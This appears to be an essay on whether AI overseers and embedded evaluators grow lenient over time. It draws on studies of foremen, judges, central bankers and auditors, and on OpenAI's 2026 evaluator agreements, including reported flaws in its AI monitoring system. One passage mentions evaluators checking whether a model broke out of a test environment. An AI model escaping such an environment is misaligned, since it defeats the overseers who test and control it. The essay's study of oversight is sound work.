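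She also checked whether officials already held supranational views when they joined. About a quarter gave European ideals as a reason for joining, while 39% mentioned their careers. Officials appointed to top posts by Jacques Delors, an especially ambitious Commission president, were slightly more supranational than others, but the difference could have been due to chance. She notes that a proper test would compare officials with people who decided not to apply and with applicants the Commission rejected.

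If the result holds for AI overseers, their age when they start should affect how much their views change. Most directors and trustees arrive in mid-career or later with settled views. Ben Bernanke had already chaired the Federal Reserve before he became a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and a few meetings a year seem unlikely to change his basic outlook. A researcher who joins a developer's policy staff at 24 and applies its safety rules as their first serious job is more like the officials who joined young.

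How much a new role changes someone's attitudes should also depend on the topic. Lieberman asked about things foremen dealt with every day, while Hooghe asked mainly about how Europe should be governed in the future. She argues that people's broad values come largely from socialisation, but that self-interest has more influence when they can see how an issue will affect their careers.

Her results on independence from national governments fit that argument. In the first survey, officials whose compatriots were well organised in Brussels, and who could therefore expect help with promotion, gave less support to independence. Support was about 0.9 points lower on the seven-point scale for each step up on a three-step measure of organisation. In 1999 the Commission resigned over allegations of fraud and nepotism, and it then began to reward merit more than nationality. By the second survey the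 link had disappeared. However, the questions on independence had also changed, and Hooghe describes an organisation in turmoil, so the new incentives may not be the only reason.

An overseer's estimate of the danger from AI may therefore be harder to influence than her view of whether her committee should have to answer to outside auditors.

### Why a role might change someone

Lieberman suggested two explanations for the foremen's change. The first is that promotion gave them a new **reference group**, meaning the people whose opinions someone uses to judge her own. A worker who complained about managers had friends who agreed with him. Once he became a foreman, he ate and argued with other foremen, who would have found the same complaint odd.

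The second is that people adjust their attitudes to what they do. A foreman who has to enforce output standards all day may come to think them fair, because it is uncomfortable to enforce a rule he thinks is unfair. Psychologists call this discomfort cognitive dissonance, and it can lead people to justify their actions long afterward. The psychologist Kelman studied what happens to people's attitudes after they act contrary to them, and applied the idea to psychotherapy and conflict resolution.

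Judith, the invented committee member, voted for a release in her second year. If she later decides the model was too dangerous, she has to accept that she helped release it. It would be easier to conclude that the risk was tolerable. The same pressure could make an overseer stricter. If she had voted against the model and delayed it for six months, she would have a reason to keep believing the delay was necessary.

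The duties of a role can change a person's views even when she has nothing to justify, because they determine which problems she has to solve and therefore thinks about. A foreman worries about the day's output because somebody will ask him about it. An AI company's policy staff may spend most of their time on whether a safeguard will delay a product and little on what would happen if it failed, while a government tester spends her days looking for such failures.

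A new role also gives a person new information. A foreman, for example, sees how managers set standards. If this information alone changes his mind, the change counts as learning rather than socialisation.

Self-justification and learning are easy to confuse. In several experiments, people who had to present the arguments for a position came to accept it more than people who only heard them, though other experiments had mixed results. The presenters may have been justifying what they had said, or arguing for the other side may have made them consider evidence they would normally dismiss, which is closer to learning. An employee who writes the public defence of her company's safety policy might be persuaded either way.

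*International Institutions and Socialization in Europe*, the framework paper for a group of studies that includes Hooghe's, also distinguishes people who are persuaded from people who play a role or calculate what will benefit them. Someone can behave exactly as her colleagues expect for years without being persuaded. If she is only calculating, her private beliefs may not have changed at all, and her public agreement is strategic.

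### What should happen when the person leaves

While someone is in a role, all these processes can push her in the same direction, so her answers at that time can't show which of them is at work. They differ in what they predict for afterwards:

| Process | Expected after she leaves |
|---|---|
| New reference group | Her views slowly return if she goes back to her old colleagues, but not if she joins people like the ones she left |
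| Duties | Her views follow her next job, mainly on subjects the old job covered |
| Information | The change lasts until she sees new evidence |
| Justifying her own acts | The change lasts, most of all on decisions she took herself |
| Career incentives or strategic expression | Her answers change as soon as the incentives do, perhaps before she leaves |

Lieberman's former foremen mostly fit the first two rows. They returned to their old colleagues and their old work, so the study can't show which mattered more. If they had mainly been justifying their own decisions as foremen, more of the change in their attitudes should have lasted.

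One change in the foremen's answers lasted after they returned to the shop floor. Lieberman asked whether the company would leave a worker's output standard alone even if he produced a great deal. In 1951, two of the eight believed it would. Five believed it as foremen, and six after they had gone back. This is a question of fact about how managers behave, and a foreman is well placed to learn the answer. He wouldn't forget it when he became a worker again, even if he again wanted a stronger union. With eight people this is only a hint, but it is what one would expect if the role had both taught them something and temporarily changed their loyalties.

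Strategic answers could also explain much of the reversal. A foreman who doubted that the survey was confidential had a reason to praise the company, and less reason after it demoted him. Surveying people several times after they leave a role could help separate this from a real change of attitude, because strategic answers should change at once, while the influence of colleagues should fade over months.

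AI overseers who leave will often be poor subjects for this test. Some move to jobs with the same influences, as Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar did when he left Anthropic's trust to work for the company. Others may still be bound by agreements not to criticise a former employer. Those who resign out of alarm, as Jacob Coxon did, have changed their minds before they leave, so a stricter view afterwards is weak evidence of how the job influenced them.

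The recession was useful to Lieberman because it removed foremen from the role for reasons that had little to do with their opinions. Fixed terms, like the one-year terms on OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, could do the same for AI overseers. If an organisation replaced them on schedule, however strict they had been, a researcher could survey them in their last month and again a year or two later. Those who returned to a university or a public agency would be most like the eight men who went back to the shop floor.

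## Do judges and central bankers drift in office?

Lieberman's foremen changed within about a year, but he had only three surveys, the last of 40 people. Judges and central bankers leave much longer records, because they vote for years and each vote is published under their name. They also have some protection from dismissal, so a change in their votes is less likely to be an attempt to keep their jobs.

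Most US Supreme Court justices have moved to the left or right in office, though nobody has established why. New members of the Bank of England's interest-rate committee have tended to become less tough on inflation after about a year. The best-supported explanation is that they initially acted tougher than they really were, which would mean their votes changed without their beliefs changing.

### How to estimate a position from votes

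The simplest measure of a judge's position is the percentage of her votes that go one way, but it can mislead if the cases change. Suppose a judge sides with the defendant in nine out of ten disputes over police searches one year, and in one out of ten the next. By this measure she has become much harsher, but she may have applied the same standard throughout if the police usually had no warrant in the first year's cases and usually had one in the second year's. Epstein, Martin and colleagues (2007), in *Ideological Drift Among Supreme Court Justices*, use an example like this to criticise earlier studies, including one of Epstein's own.

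Their method compares justices who vote on the same case and places all nine on a line from most liberal to most conservative. A liberal vote usually means siding with a criminal defendant or someone who claims discrimination. If three justices vote liberal and six vote conservative, the case probably splits the line between the third and fourth justices. Researchers call that split the case's cut point, and each justice's place on the line her ideal point. If the justice who used to stand fourth keeps joining the liberal three, she has probably moved to the left of at least one colleague.

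In practice, a computer uses the justices' estimated positions to locate the cases, then uses the cases to improve the justices' positions, and repeats this many times. Justices who never sat together can go on the same scale if they had a colleague in common. Earl Warren and Antonin Scalia, for example, both served with William Brennan.

The method can't detect a shift that the whole Court shares. If the votes could be explained equally well by every justice moving the same distance to the left or by a change in the cases, the method attributes them to the cases. This would be a serious weakness in a study of AI overseers. If everyone on Judith's committee slowly came to trust the company, a researcher using this method would conclude that the company's models had become safer.

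Political scientists use these scores widely, and the Martin-Quinn Scores now run to the Court's 2024 term. But their use as a measure of drift is still open to dispute. SCOTUSblog's *Academic Round-Up* describes a reply to Epstein and colleagues by the law professor Ward Farnsworth about the scores' limits in measuring drift.

### How many justices moved

Epstein and colleagues studied the 26 justices who had served at least ten annual terms since 1937. All but four moved significantly:

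| Direction | Justices | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 12 | Harry Blackmun, Sandra Day O'Connor, David Souter |
| Right | 7 | Hugo Black, Felix Frankfurter, Antonin Scalia |
| Both ways at different times | 3 | Warren Burger, William O. Douglas, John M. Harlan |
| Stable | 4 | Stephen Breyer, Frank Murphy, Potter Stewart, Clarence Thomas |

*Assessing preference change on the US Supreme Court* (Martin and Quinn, 2007) found significant change in 14 of 16 justices who had finished their service. It used the same kind of model on many of the same people, so it isn't independent confirmation.

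The record shows no clear tendency to move in one direction. If each of the 19 justices who moved only one way had been equally likely to go left or right, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 12 to 7 more than a third of the time. This fits the idea that a role pushes people in a consistent direction mainly when it puts them on one side, as promotion did for the foremen. But the method would hide part of any shift that all the justices shared.

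Blackmun's change is easiest to see without a model because he faced the same issue repeatedly. He dissented in 1972 when the Court struck down existing death penalty laws, and in 1976 he voted to uphold newly written ones, but by 1994 he had declared that he would no longer take part in applying the death penalty. He once told a reporter that he was no more liberal than before, but he also said he would be disappointed in a justice who didn't develop on the Court.

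Most justices moved, but who was appointed still mattered a great deal because justices already differed widely before taking office. Epstein and colleagues compared newspaper editorials written before each justice's confirmation with the percentage of conservative votes the justice later cast. The correlation was about 0.8, so the editors' ratings accounted for almost two-thirds of the variation between justices.

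### When and why they moved

When those ratings were used to predict a justice's position, the typical error was 37% larger in the tenth term than in the first. By their tenth terms, all but three justices had differed significantly from their first-term positions. Warren moved left after about his first term and then stayed there, whereas Frankfurter began moving right around his second. O'Connor changed little for about ten terms, then slowly moved left.

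It is less certain that new justices generally go through an unsettled period. *On the Perils of Drawing Inferences about Supreme Court Justices* (Epstein, Quinn and colleagues, 2008) describes one study that found unstable first-year voting in most justices and another that found such effects in about half. Other scholars think the pattern is too uncommon to be a general rule.

The 2007 study suggests several reasons for drift but tests none of them. Justices might respond to one another, public opinion, the president in office or the prospect of favourable press coverage. Burger's most liberal terms, for example, came while Jimmy Carter, a Democrat, was president. Some of these explanations involve a real change of mind, and others only strategic voting.

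William Rehnquist was an extreme conservative when he became Chief Justice in 1986, and in every later term he was significantly more liberal than he had been in 1985. Scalia joined the Court at the same time. *Drift, Draft, or Drag*, a study of how justices react to new colleagues, finds that the Court as a whole tends to move against the ideological change a new member brings, especially in 1938–48 and 1975–95. Rehnquist may therefore have been reacting to Scalia, to his new duties or to both. If AI safety committees behave similarly, appointing a strict member could make some of the others vote more leniently, partly offsetting the appointment's effect.

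Drift matters more when the person who drifts is near the middle of the group. Scalia became more conservative, but he was already so conservative that the change probably affected few of his votes. O'Connor was probably the Court's middle member in nine of her 25 terms, so even a modest change in her views could change the result of a case. Epstein and colleagues think that if she had kept her early position, she would probably not have cast the fifth vote to uphold a law school's affirmative action programme in 2003. On a five-member AI safety committee, a small change in the third-strictest member's views could likewise decide whether a model is released, while a much larger change in the strictest member's views might have no effect.

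### The Bank of England's committee

The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) sets UK interest rates. Five of its nine members are executives of the Bank and four come from outside. Each has one vote, and the Bank publishes each member's vote. Higher rates hold down inflation but reduce economic output, so members have to decide how much evidence of inflation justifies the lost output.

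In *First Impressions Matter*, Hansen and McMahon (2016) analysed 1,246 votes by 27 members at 142 monthly meetings between June 1997 and March 2009. They reduced each meeting to a choice between a higher and a lower rate, and compared members' votes during their first 18 meetings with their later votes. They allowed for lasting differences between members and for anything that made everyone more likely to vote one way at a particular meeting, so neither turnover on the committee nor an economic change that affected all members alike can explain the result.

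After 18 meetings, members were 9.2 percentage points less likely to vote for the higher rate. Most of the change seems to have come early. In a separate calculation, members were 7.7 points less likely to vote for the higher rate after their first year, and that likelihood did not fall significantly further after the second or third.

Even this could mislead, because experience might make members better at judging the economy. The better a member's judgement, the more she votes on the evidence and the less on her general inclination. Members who start out inclined towards high rates could therefore vote for them less often over time, even if that inclination never changes.

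Hansen and McMahon therefore estimated members' accuracy separately from the amount of evidence they required. Accuracy barely changed with experience, but the evidence required rose sharply. On average, new members voted for the higher rate when they thought the chance that the economy was in an inflationary state was above about 47% (odds of 0.87 to 1), while experienced members did so only when they thought it was above about 76% (odds of 3.17 to 1).

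This is the central banker's version of Judith's limit, *t*, and on the MPC it rose.

### Acting tough to build a reputation

*t* could rise because members came to care more about output and less about inflation. Hansen and McMahon offer a different explanation, signalling, in which members' preferences don't change.

The public doesn't know how tough a new member of a rate-setting committee will be. If she votes for high rates, people conclude that she probably dislikes inflation and expect less of it in future. Lower expectations help to keep inflation itself down, so a new member gains something extra from a tough vote. Later, her votes have less effect on what people expect, and she can vote according to her own view of the balance between inflation and output.

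In a simplified version of their model, a member votes for the higher rate when her estimate of the chance of an inflationary state exceeds:

t = 1/2 + w(a − d)/2m

Here *w* is the weight she puts on output, *a* is the immediate benefit to output from a lower rate, and *m* is the cost of setting the wrong rate. The remaining term, *d*, is the later cost of a low vote, which leads the public to expect more inflation. For an experienced member in the model, *d* is zero. With the invented values *m* = 1, *a* = 0.5 and, for new members, *d* = 0.4, the limits are:

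| | New member | Experienced member |
|---|---|---|
| Cares a little about output (w = 0.2) | 51% | 55% |
| Cares a lot about output (w = 1) | 55% | 75% |

Neither member has changed her estimate of the danger or the weight she puts on output between the two periods. An outsider who saw only the votes might still think that both had softened, one of them a great deal.

The model predicts a larger shift among members who care more about output, because they have more to gain from lower expected inflation. The votes fit that prediction. The required odds rose from 0.33 to 1.58 among members with a tougher record and from 1.52 to 11.22 among those with a more lenient record.

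Part of that contrast may come from how the researchers sorted the members. They used the votes members cast after their first 18 meetings, so someone who happened to cast many low votes then would appear both to be more lenient and to have changed more. Comparing Bank executives with outside members avoids this problem, because a member's status doesn't depend on their votes. The required odds rose from 0.17 to 0.78 among executives and from 1.42 to 7.18 among outsiders, who were more lenient from the start. This also fits the model, although Hansen and McMahon note that the public may have known more about the executives' views, which would have given executives less reason to signal.

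Learning explains the shift less well. If members had been learning the same facts about how the economy works, their standards should have become more alike over time, but they moved further apart. Members with different careers before and after the MPC all showed the shift, so ambition for a particular kind of job doesn't seem to explain it. In *First impressions matter*, an earlier version of the study, Hansen and McMahon (2011) also found no evidence of capture by industry.

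However, the signalling explanation is inferred from votes. Nobody asked the members in confidence how much inflation they would tolerate, so some may really have come to care more about output. Comparing public votes with confidential answers would help separate the two explanations, as it would for AI overseers.

### How much does secure tenure matter?

Supreme Court justices hold office for life, and removing one over a political disagreement is almost impossible. They face no elections, and no higher court can overrule them. Yet 22 of the 26 moved, so people can drift a long way without fear of dismissal.

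Life tenure doesn't protect judges from all pressure. In 1937, Supreme Court Justice Owen Roberts stopped siding with the justices who opposed President Franklin D. Roosevelt's economic programme. Roosevelt was then proposing to add a seat to the Court for every justice who had reached 70, which would have let him outnumber his opponents without removing any of them. Scholars still disagree about whether the plan influenced Roberts.

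MPC members have less protection, since most serve three-year terms and need reappointment to stay longer. Hansen and McMahon found no difference in how members voted in the last nine months of a term, when any shift toward lower rates to win reappointment should have been strongest. They also found that Bank executives who were tougher on inflation were, if anything, more likely to be reappointed.

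Neither study compares officials who have secure jobs with similar people who could easily lose theirs, so neither can show how much more officials would drift with less protection. AI overseers have good reason to consider the risk of removal, since three of the four directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 soon left OpenAI's board. A later director might vote more leniently to keep her seat.

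### What carries over to AI overseers

Like the MPC, an AI safety committee relies on a few experts to make hard decisions from uncertain evidence. Hansen and McMahon expect signalling to be stronger on smaller committees, where each member has more influence over the result. They also suggest that bank regulators could use signalling. A regulator who takes a hard line early may convince banks that she will punish risky behaviour, and then have to intervene less often.

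The same could happen at an AI company. Suppose a new director votes against releasing a model because the company tested it poorly. The company tests its next model more thoroughly, and she votes to release it. Her votes make her look more lenient, but she may have applied the same standard both times, and her first vote may have led the company to improve its testing.

A new member of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee would have a different audience from a central banker's. There is no public record of how the committee's members vote, so they can't build a public reputation as MPC members do. Their fellow directors and the company's executives may know how they vote, and a new member may want those people to think her reasonable rather than strict. She might then agree more than she would like at first and become stricter once they trust her.

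Central banks provide some evidence for that pattern too. Hansen and McMahon describe a study of the US Federal Reserve that found the presidents of its regional banks became tougher on inflation near the end of their service. The researchers thought the presidents had at first gone along with the chair, who expected agreement. Even on the MPC, where members are free to disagree, experienced members were 16 percentage points more likely than new ones to vote against the majority.

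Secrecy also prevents outsiders from estimating overseers' positions as they do for justices, and even access to the votes might not be enough. A committee that made six release decisions a year would need almost 24 years to match the MPC's 142 meetings. Unanimous decisions would help very little, because they don't show which members are stricter.

Differences in tenure also limit the comparison with judges. The justices in the 2007 study served for 21.4 years on average, while Helen Toner was on OpenAI's board for about two. A shift as slow as O'Connor's would barely have begun in two years. The MPC's shift after the first year is more relevant, and it makes an overseer's first few votes a poor baseline for measuring later change.

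## Does working close to a firm soften its inspectors?

Inspectors work inside the organisation they are assessing, sometimes for years, whereas judges and central bankers mostly decide from a distance. Inspectors also often need help from the organisation's staff to find out anything. Embedded evaluators at AI companies will be in the same position, and OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to admit four groups of them.

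Research on older kinds of inspection suggests that closeness makes inspectors more lenient, mainly when the firm chooses and pays them. There is weaker evidence that inspectors soften simply because they know a place well. Two of OpenAI's four evaluator groups have published how long they stay, which is six weeks for one and four months for the other. That leaves little time for friendships to form, but the evaluators depend on the company for nearly everything they see.

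### Three effects of closeness

An inspector who visits the same firm for years gets to know its people and gets used to how they do things, which may make her more forgiving. She may also depend on the firm for her fee, for access to records or for her next contract, which gives her a reason not to upset it. But she also learns things like which records to ask for and which manager gives vague answers. With that knowledge, she will find more wrong with a badly run firm and have good grounds to relax about a well-run one.

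The number of problems in her reports mixes these effects together. A problem gets into a report only if the inspector notices it, judges it serious and writes it down:

problems reported = real problems × share noticed × share of those judged serious × share of those written down

Suppose a factory has 20 real problems. A newcomer notices ten, thinks they are all serious and reports them all. A colleague who has inspected the factory for six years notices 16. She excuses four because she knows how hard the managers are trying, and leaves out three more because the factory is paying her, so she reports nine. The two reports list almost the same number of problems, although the second inspector knows far more and has excused or hidden seven.

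To tell how working close to a firm has affected an inspector, a researcher needs evidence besides her report, such as an independent measurement of the firm's actual problems or the inspector's private opinion.

### Examiners who take turns at the same bank

Many American banks have state charters, and state and federal regulators take turns examining them, usually every 12 or 18 months. Both apply the same rules and rate banks on the same scale, from 1 for a sound bank to 5 for one in serious danger of failing. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) used this rotation to compare the two. Because the turns follow a set schedule, a troubled bank can't arrange to get the more lenient examiner.

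Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners. State examiners then partly reversed this by upgrading banks more often. Banks also reported worse loans and higher capital ratios when the federal regulator was in charge.

States with more lenient regulators later had more bank failures and lower repayment of government aid. This counts against the idea that state examiners were milder because they knew the local banks better, since banks in the most lenient states should then have done no worse than others. However, this is a comparison between states, which differ in other ways.

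The study is weaker evidence about familiarity, because it compares institutions rather than following examiners as they get to know a bank. Agarwal and colleagues traced the gap mainly to the weight regulators gave local economic conditions, and partly to differences in their resources. They found no support for the idea that regulators' self-interest, including hopes of a later job in banking, explained it. A state examiner may worry that downgrading a bank will reduce lending in her town. A government tester of AI models could face similar pressure if her ministry also wants AI companies to invest in the country.

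### Auditors who return to the same factory

Global brands often rely on private auditors to check for problems such as child labour or blocked fire exits at their suppliers' factories. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits. Auditors reported fewer violations when a member of the team had audited the factory before or when the factory itself paid for the audit.

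General experience had the opposite effect, since teams with less experience or training reported fewer violations. Auditors seem to get better at finding problems as they see more factories, but to report fewer when they return to one they know. This fits the idea that familiarity softens auditors better than the idea that they are better informed on return visits, because an auditor who knows a building should find more of its faults.

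Returning auditors may have listed fewer violations for reasons other than leniency. A factory may have fixed the specific problems that the same auditor reported last time. Returning auditors also weren't assigned at random, and if they tended to go back to factories that had caused little trouble, their shorter lists could be accurate. The researchers had the auditors' reports but no independent count of the violations in each factory.

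### Changing who chooses and pays

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat did have independent measurements. Some polluting plants there must have a private auditor measure their emissions every year and report to the state regulator. Normally the plant chooses and pays the auditor.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors under the ordinary system reported only 7% of plants exceeding the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true figure was 59%. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit.

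For two years, the researchers and the regulator put about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, under a different system:

- The plants no longer chose their auditors, who received random assignments.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent staff measured a sample of the same emissions again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant was within pollution limits. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants.

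Random assignment rules out cleaner plants as the reason for the honest reports. Differences between auditors don't explain the result either, because some auditors worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one. Their reports in the same period varied with who had hired them, so it looks like they were adjusting what they reported strategically rather than gradually changing their views.

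The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much it mattered by itself who paid the auditors. An auditor who was paid from a central fund but still needed the plant to choose her again the next year might have kept reporting false readings. The second measurements may also have kept auditors honest no matter who paid them.

### Does the bias reach private judgement?

An auditor who knowingly reports a false number can stop as soon as someone other than her client pays her, but one who has come to believe what suits her client is harder to correct. The Gujarat auditors probably knew their reports were false, because a pollution meter reading leaves little to interpret. A financial auditor can fool herself much more easily, because she might have to judge whether a company's estimate of future losses is reasonable.

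In *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (2010), Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman tested whether acting for a client biases people's private judgements. Participants valued a fictional company while representing one side in a possible sale. They stated a value publicly and also gave private judgements, which they had a clear incentive to make objective. The private judgements leaned the same way as the public ones, which suggests that participants believed their own biased valuations and weren't just serving their client in public.

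Professional auditors seem open to the same influence. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) describes an experiment in which working auditors judged ambiguous accounting cases for imaginary clients, and no money changed hands. Those who imagined that the company had hired them were about 30% more likely to approve the accounts than those who imagined working for an outside investor.

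These are short exercises about invented companies, and a real auditor has a reputation and a licence to lose. Still, they show that a bias can begin as soon as someone takes a side, before she has had time to make friends at the firm. They also suggest that rules against lying will miss part of the problem, because a biased auditor may sincerely believe what she reports.

AI evaluators make both kinds of judgement. Checking whether a model broke out of a test environment is nearly as definite as reading a meter. This bias has much more room to affect how they judge whether the company's explanation is adequate or the remaining risk is acceptable.

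### Moving inspectors on

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps resident inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant. They have an office on site and see the same managers every day. To protect their objectivity, the NRC limits them to seven years at one plant, up from five.

When an inspector rotates to a new plant, much of what she knew about the old one is little use, because every plant has its own equipment, history and habits. Her successor at the old plant may take a year or more to notice things she would have spotted in a morning. In the earlier example, rotation should raise the share of problems an inspector judges serious and lower the share she notices. Which effect is larger will depend on how hard the plant is to understand.

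Financial auditing offers some evidence that inspectors who are new to a firm can miss serious problems. Carcello and Nagy (2004), in *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting*, found that fraud was more likely in the first three years of an audit firm's work for a company, but no more likely when the relationship had been long. Companies planning fraud may also be more likely to change auditors, so the auditors' inexperience might not fully explain the result.

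One compromise is to replace the people but keep the organisation. American law requires the lead partner on a public company's audit to step down after five years, but the audit firm can stay and keep its files. The NRC can do something similar at plants with more than one resident inspector by moving them at different times.

The NRC also shows that inspectors can work close to a firm without depending on it. Industry fees cover most of the agency's budget, but a plant can't choose its inspectors or withhold fees because it dislikes them. Federal rules require plants to give resident inspectors the same access as regular plant employees, and forbid staff to warn one another that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to.

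### The evaluators OpenAI admitted

Sam Altman promised something close to that standard in September 2026, saying that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI. OpenAI named the first four groups on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce test models for dangerous behaviour, and METR had already investigated the Hugging Face attack. The fourth, Goodfire, is a company that studies what goes on inside models.

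| | What OpenAI agreed to | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months, with two public reports | OpenAI decides which employees they may talk to |
| METR | Freedom to set its own priorities within one large training run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Six weeks from early December, with a public report | No published results on models that only OpenAI uses |
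| Goodfire | Researchers working on models during training | The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed account of the terms. Transluce and its staff take no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

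Transluce controls the content of its report, but OpenAI sees the report first and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. The complete version goes to OpenAI's safety committee, the SSC, which can also hear disputes about access or redactions.

Apollo's team has somewhat different terms. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can withhold material because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but agreed not to hide data just because it is unflattering. thezvi quotes a similar rule on redactions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

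### Does the access match the promise?

Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, made the same complaint about the whole programme. She pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees.

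Apollo's people may speak freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they have to tell OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. A worried engineer would have good reason to keep quiet, especially after OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October. The nuclear rules guard against this kind of management control over whom an inspector meets.

Tomek Korbak, one of the three, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was quietly abandoning. He has a dispute with the company, but the published terms support his claim about access. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has also linked the arrangements to the White House Accord,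 a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September. thezvi thinks the programme may well satisfy the accord but falls short of what Altman promised.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher, arguing that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over so much of it. The article discloses that the magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.

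### Short stays and repeat visits

Six weeks or four months is much shorter than the NRC's seven years. If familiarity builds up slowly, these evaluators should be less at risk from it than almost any inspector in the research. They may also suffer the full effects of inexperience, because someone who leaves after six weeks has barely learned where to look. METR's first inquiry into the Hugging Face attack allowed only two days on site, and later visits brought the total to six days, according to Mother Jones.

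Apollo and METR know OpenAI much better than the length of one stay suggests. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists several earlier joint projects with OpenAI. METR has tested OpenAI's models and spent part of the summer examining its monitoring system. The factory study found an effect when the same people came back, so it would matter whether Apollo and METR keep sending the same people. Both could replace one or two evaluators for each stay. However, few people have the necessary skills, and OpenAI may be able to veto new evaluators, as it can with Transluce's staff.

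A short stay offers less protection against the bias that Moore and colleagues found, because that bias needed no time to develop. It may depend more on whom the evaluator thinks she is working for than on how long she has been there. Goodfire looks the most exposed because its findings go first to OpenAI's researchers, an arrangement that thezvi compares to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, which suggests that Goodfire values its independence.

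### Who pays, and who issues the next invitation

Transluce refuses payment, which removes one reason for leniency but not the others that the Gujarat reform dealt with, because OpenAI chose the evaluator, approves its staff and controls what they see. Transluce also hopes to return early in 2027 for a longer assessment with broader access, but the two sides haven't settled the details. METR's second assessment likewise depends on agreeing its scope with OpenAI, so both evaluators will be writing their first reports while their next visits are unsettled.

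Mikita Balesni, another of the fired researchers, says that in his last week at OpenAI he saw outside auditors bargaining for small improvements in access. An evaluator in that position may soften a finding to win a concession she thinks matters more.

METR's experience is some evidence against this worry. Anthropic still invited METR in after its report on the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI signed a new agreement with it a few weeks after it published a summary of flaws in the company's monitoring system. But both invitations followed a scandal, and in a calmer year a company might not renew its invitation. The evaluators also have a reputation to protect, since a favourable report from a group nobody trusts is worth little, even to OpenAI.

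Limited access can hold back even an evaluator that doesn't depend on the company inviting it back. The UK's AI Security Institute could not verify that the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), so readers had only the company's assurance. Apollo Research makes a related case for working closely with developers in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argues that tests of a finished model come too late to catch dangers that arise during development, and that many risks depend on the company's procedures as well as on the model. If that is right, keeping evaluators at a distance would protect their independence but leave them much less able to assess the risks.

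### What the public gets to read

The rules on publication have improved. In 2025, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that evaluators needed the company's approval to publish results from pre-release tests. In June 2026, METR (2026) noted at the top of an evaluation that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve it.

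METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research reviewed the monitoring system in the summer, also under restrictive terms. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary. The evaluators could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Under the November terms, Apollo and Transluce can at least tell readers when OpenAI's restrictions affected their conclusions, and Transluce will list the access requests that OpenAI refused.

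*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This makes sense for a security hole that an attacker could use, but it also means that the public may first hear of a problem together with the news that the company has fixed it. In the CNA report's example, OpenAI said it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its live safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the repairs.

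Sending Transluce's complete report to the SSC partly makes up for the redactions, because at least one body with power over releases will see any findings OpenAI removes from the public version. But even the complete report will lack any finding that an evaluator talked herself out of, or never made because nobody showed her the evidence.

The Gujarat reform addressed some of this by sending someone else to repeat the measurements. OpenAI now has four groups of evaluators that could check samples of one another's work, but the agreements give each group a different job. As thezvi notes, none of those jobs is to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

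## Does the prospect of an industry job soften overseers?

An outside evaluator may soften a report because she wants the company to invite her back, while a government tester or a trustee may do so because the company could one day hire her. Critics call the movement of people between regulators and the firms they regulate the "revolving door."

The two most detailed studies of this question had opposite results. US patent examiners were more lenient towards the law firms that later hired them. At the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the financial markets, lawyers who left for firms that specialise in fighting the SEC had been tougher than their colleagues. Differences between the two jobs can explain much of the contrast. Several people moved between government or oversight roles and AI companies in 2026, but nobody appears to have measured how they treated their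 future employers before they moved.

### Going easy or showing skill

A government tester who would like to work for one of the developers she assesses might leave a doubtful finding out of her report so that the company's managers think well of her. Or she might hunt for flaws that nobody else can find, to show them how good she is.

deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, call the first idea the "rent-seeking" hypothesis and the second the "human capital" hypothesis. Which one applies depends on what the employer wants. If it wants someone who can influence her former colleagues, she gains most by making friends and avoiding offence. If it wants someone who understands complicated rules, she gains most by mastering them and enforcing them hard enough for people to notice.

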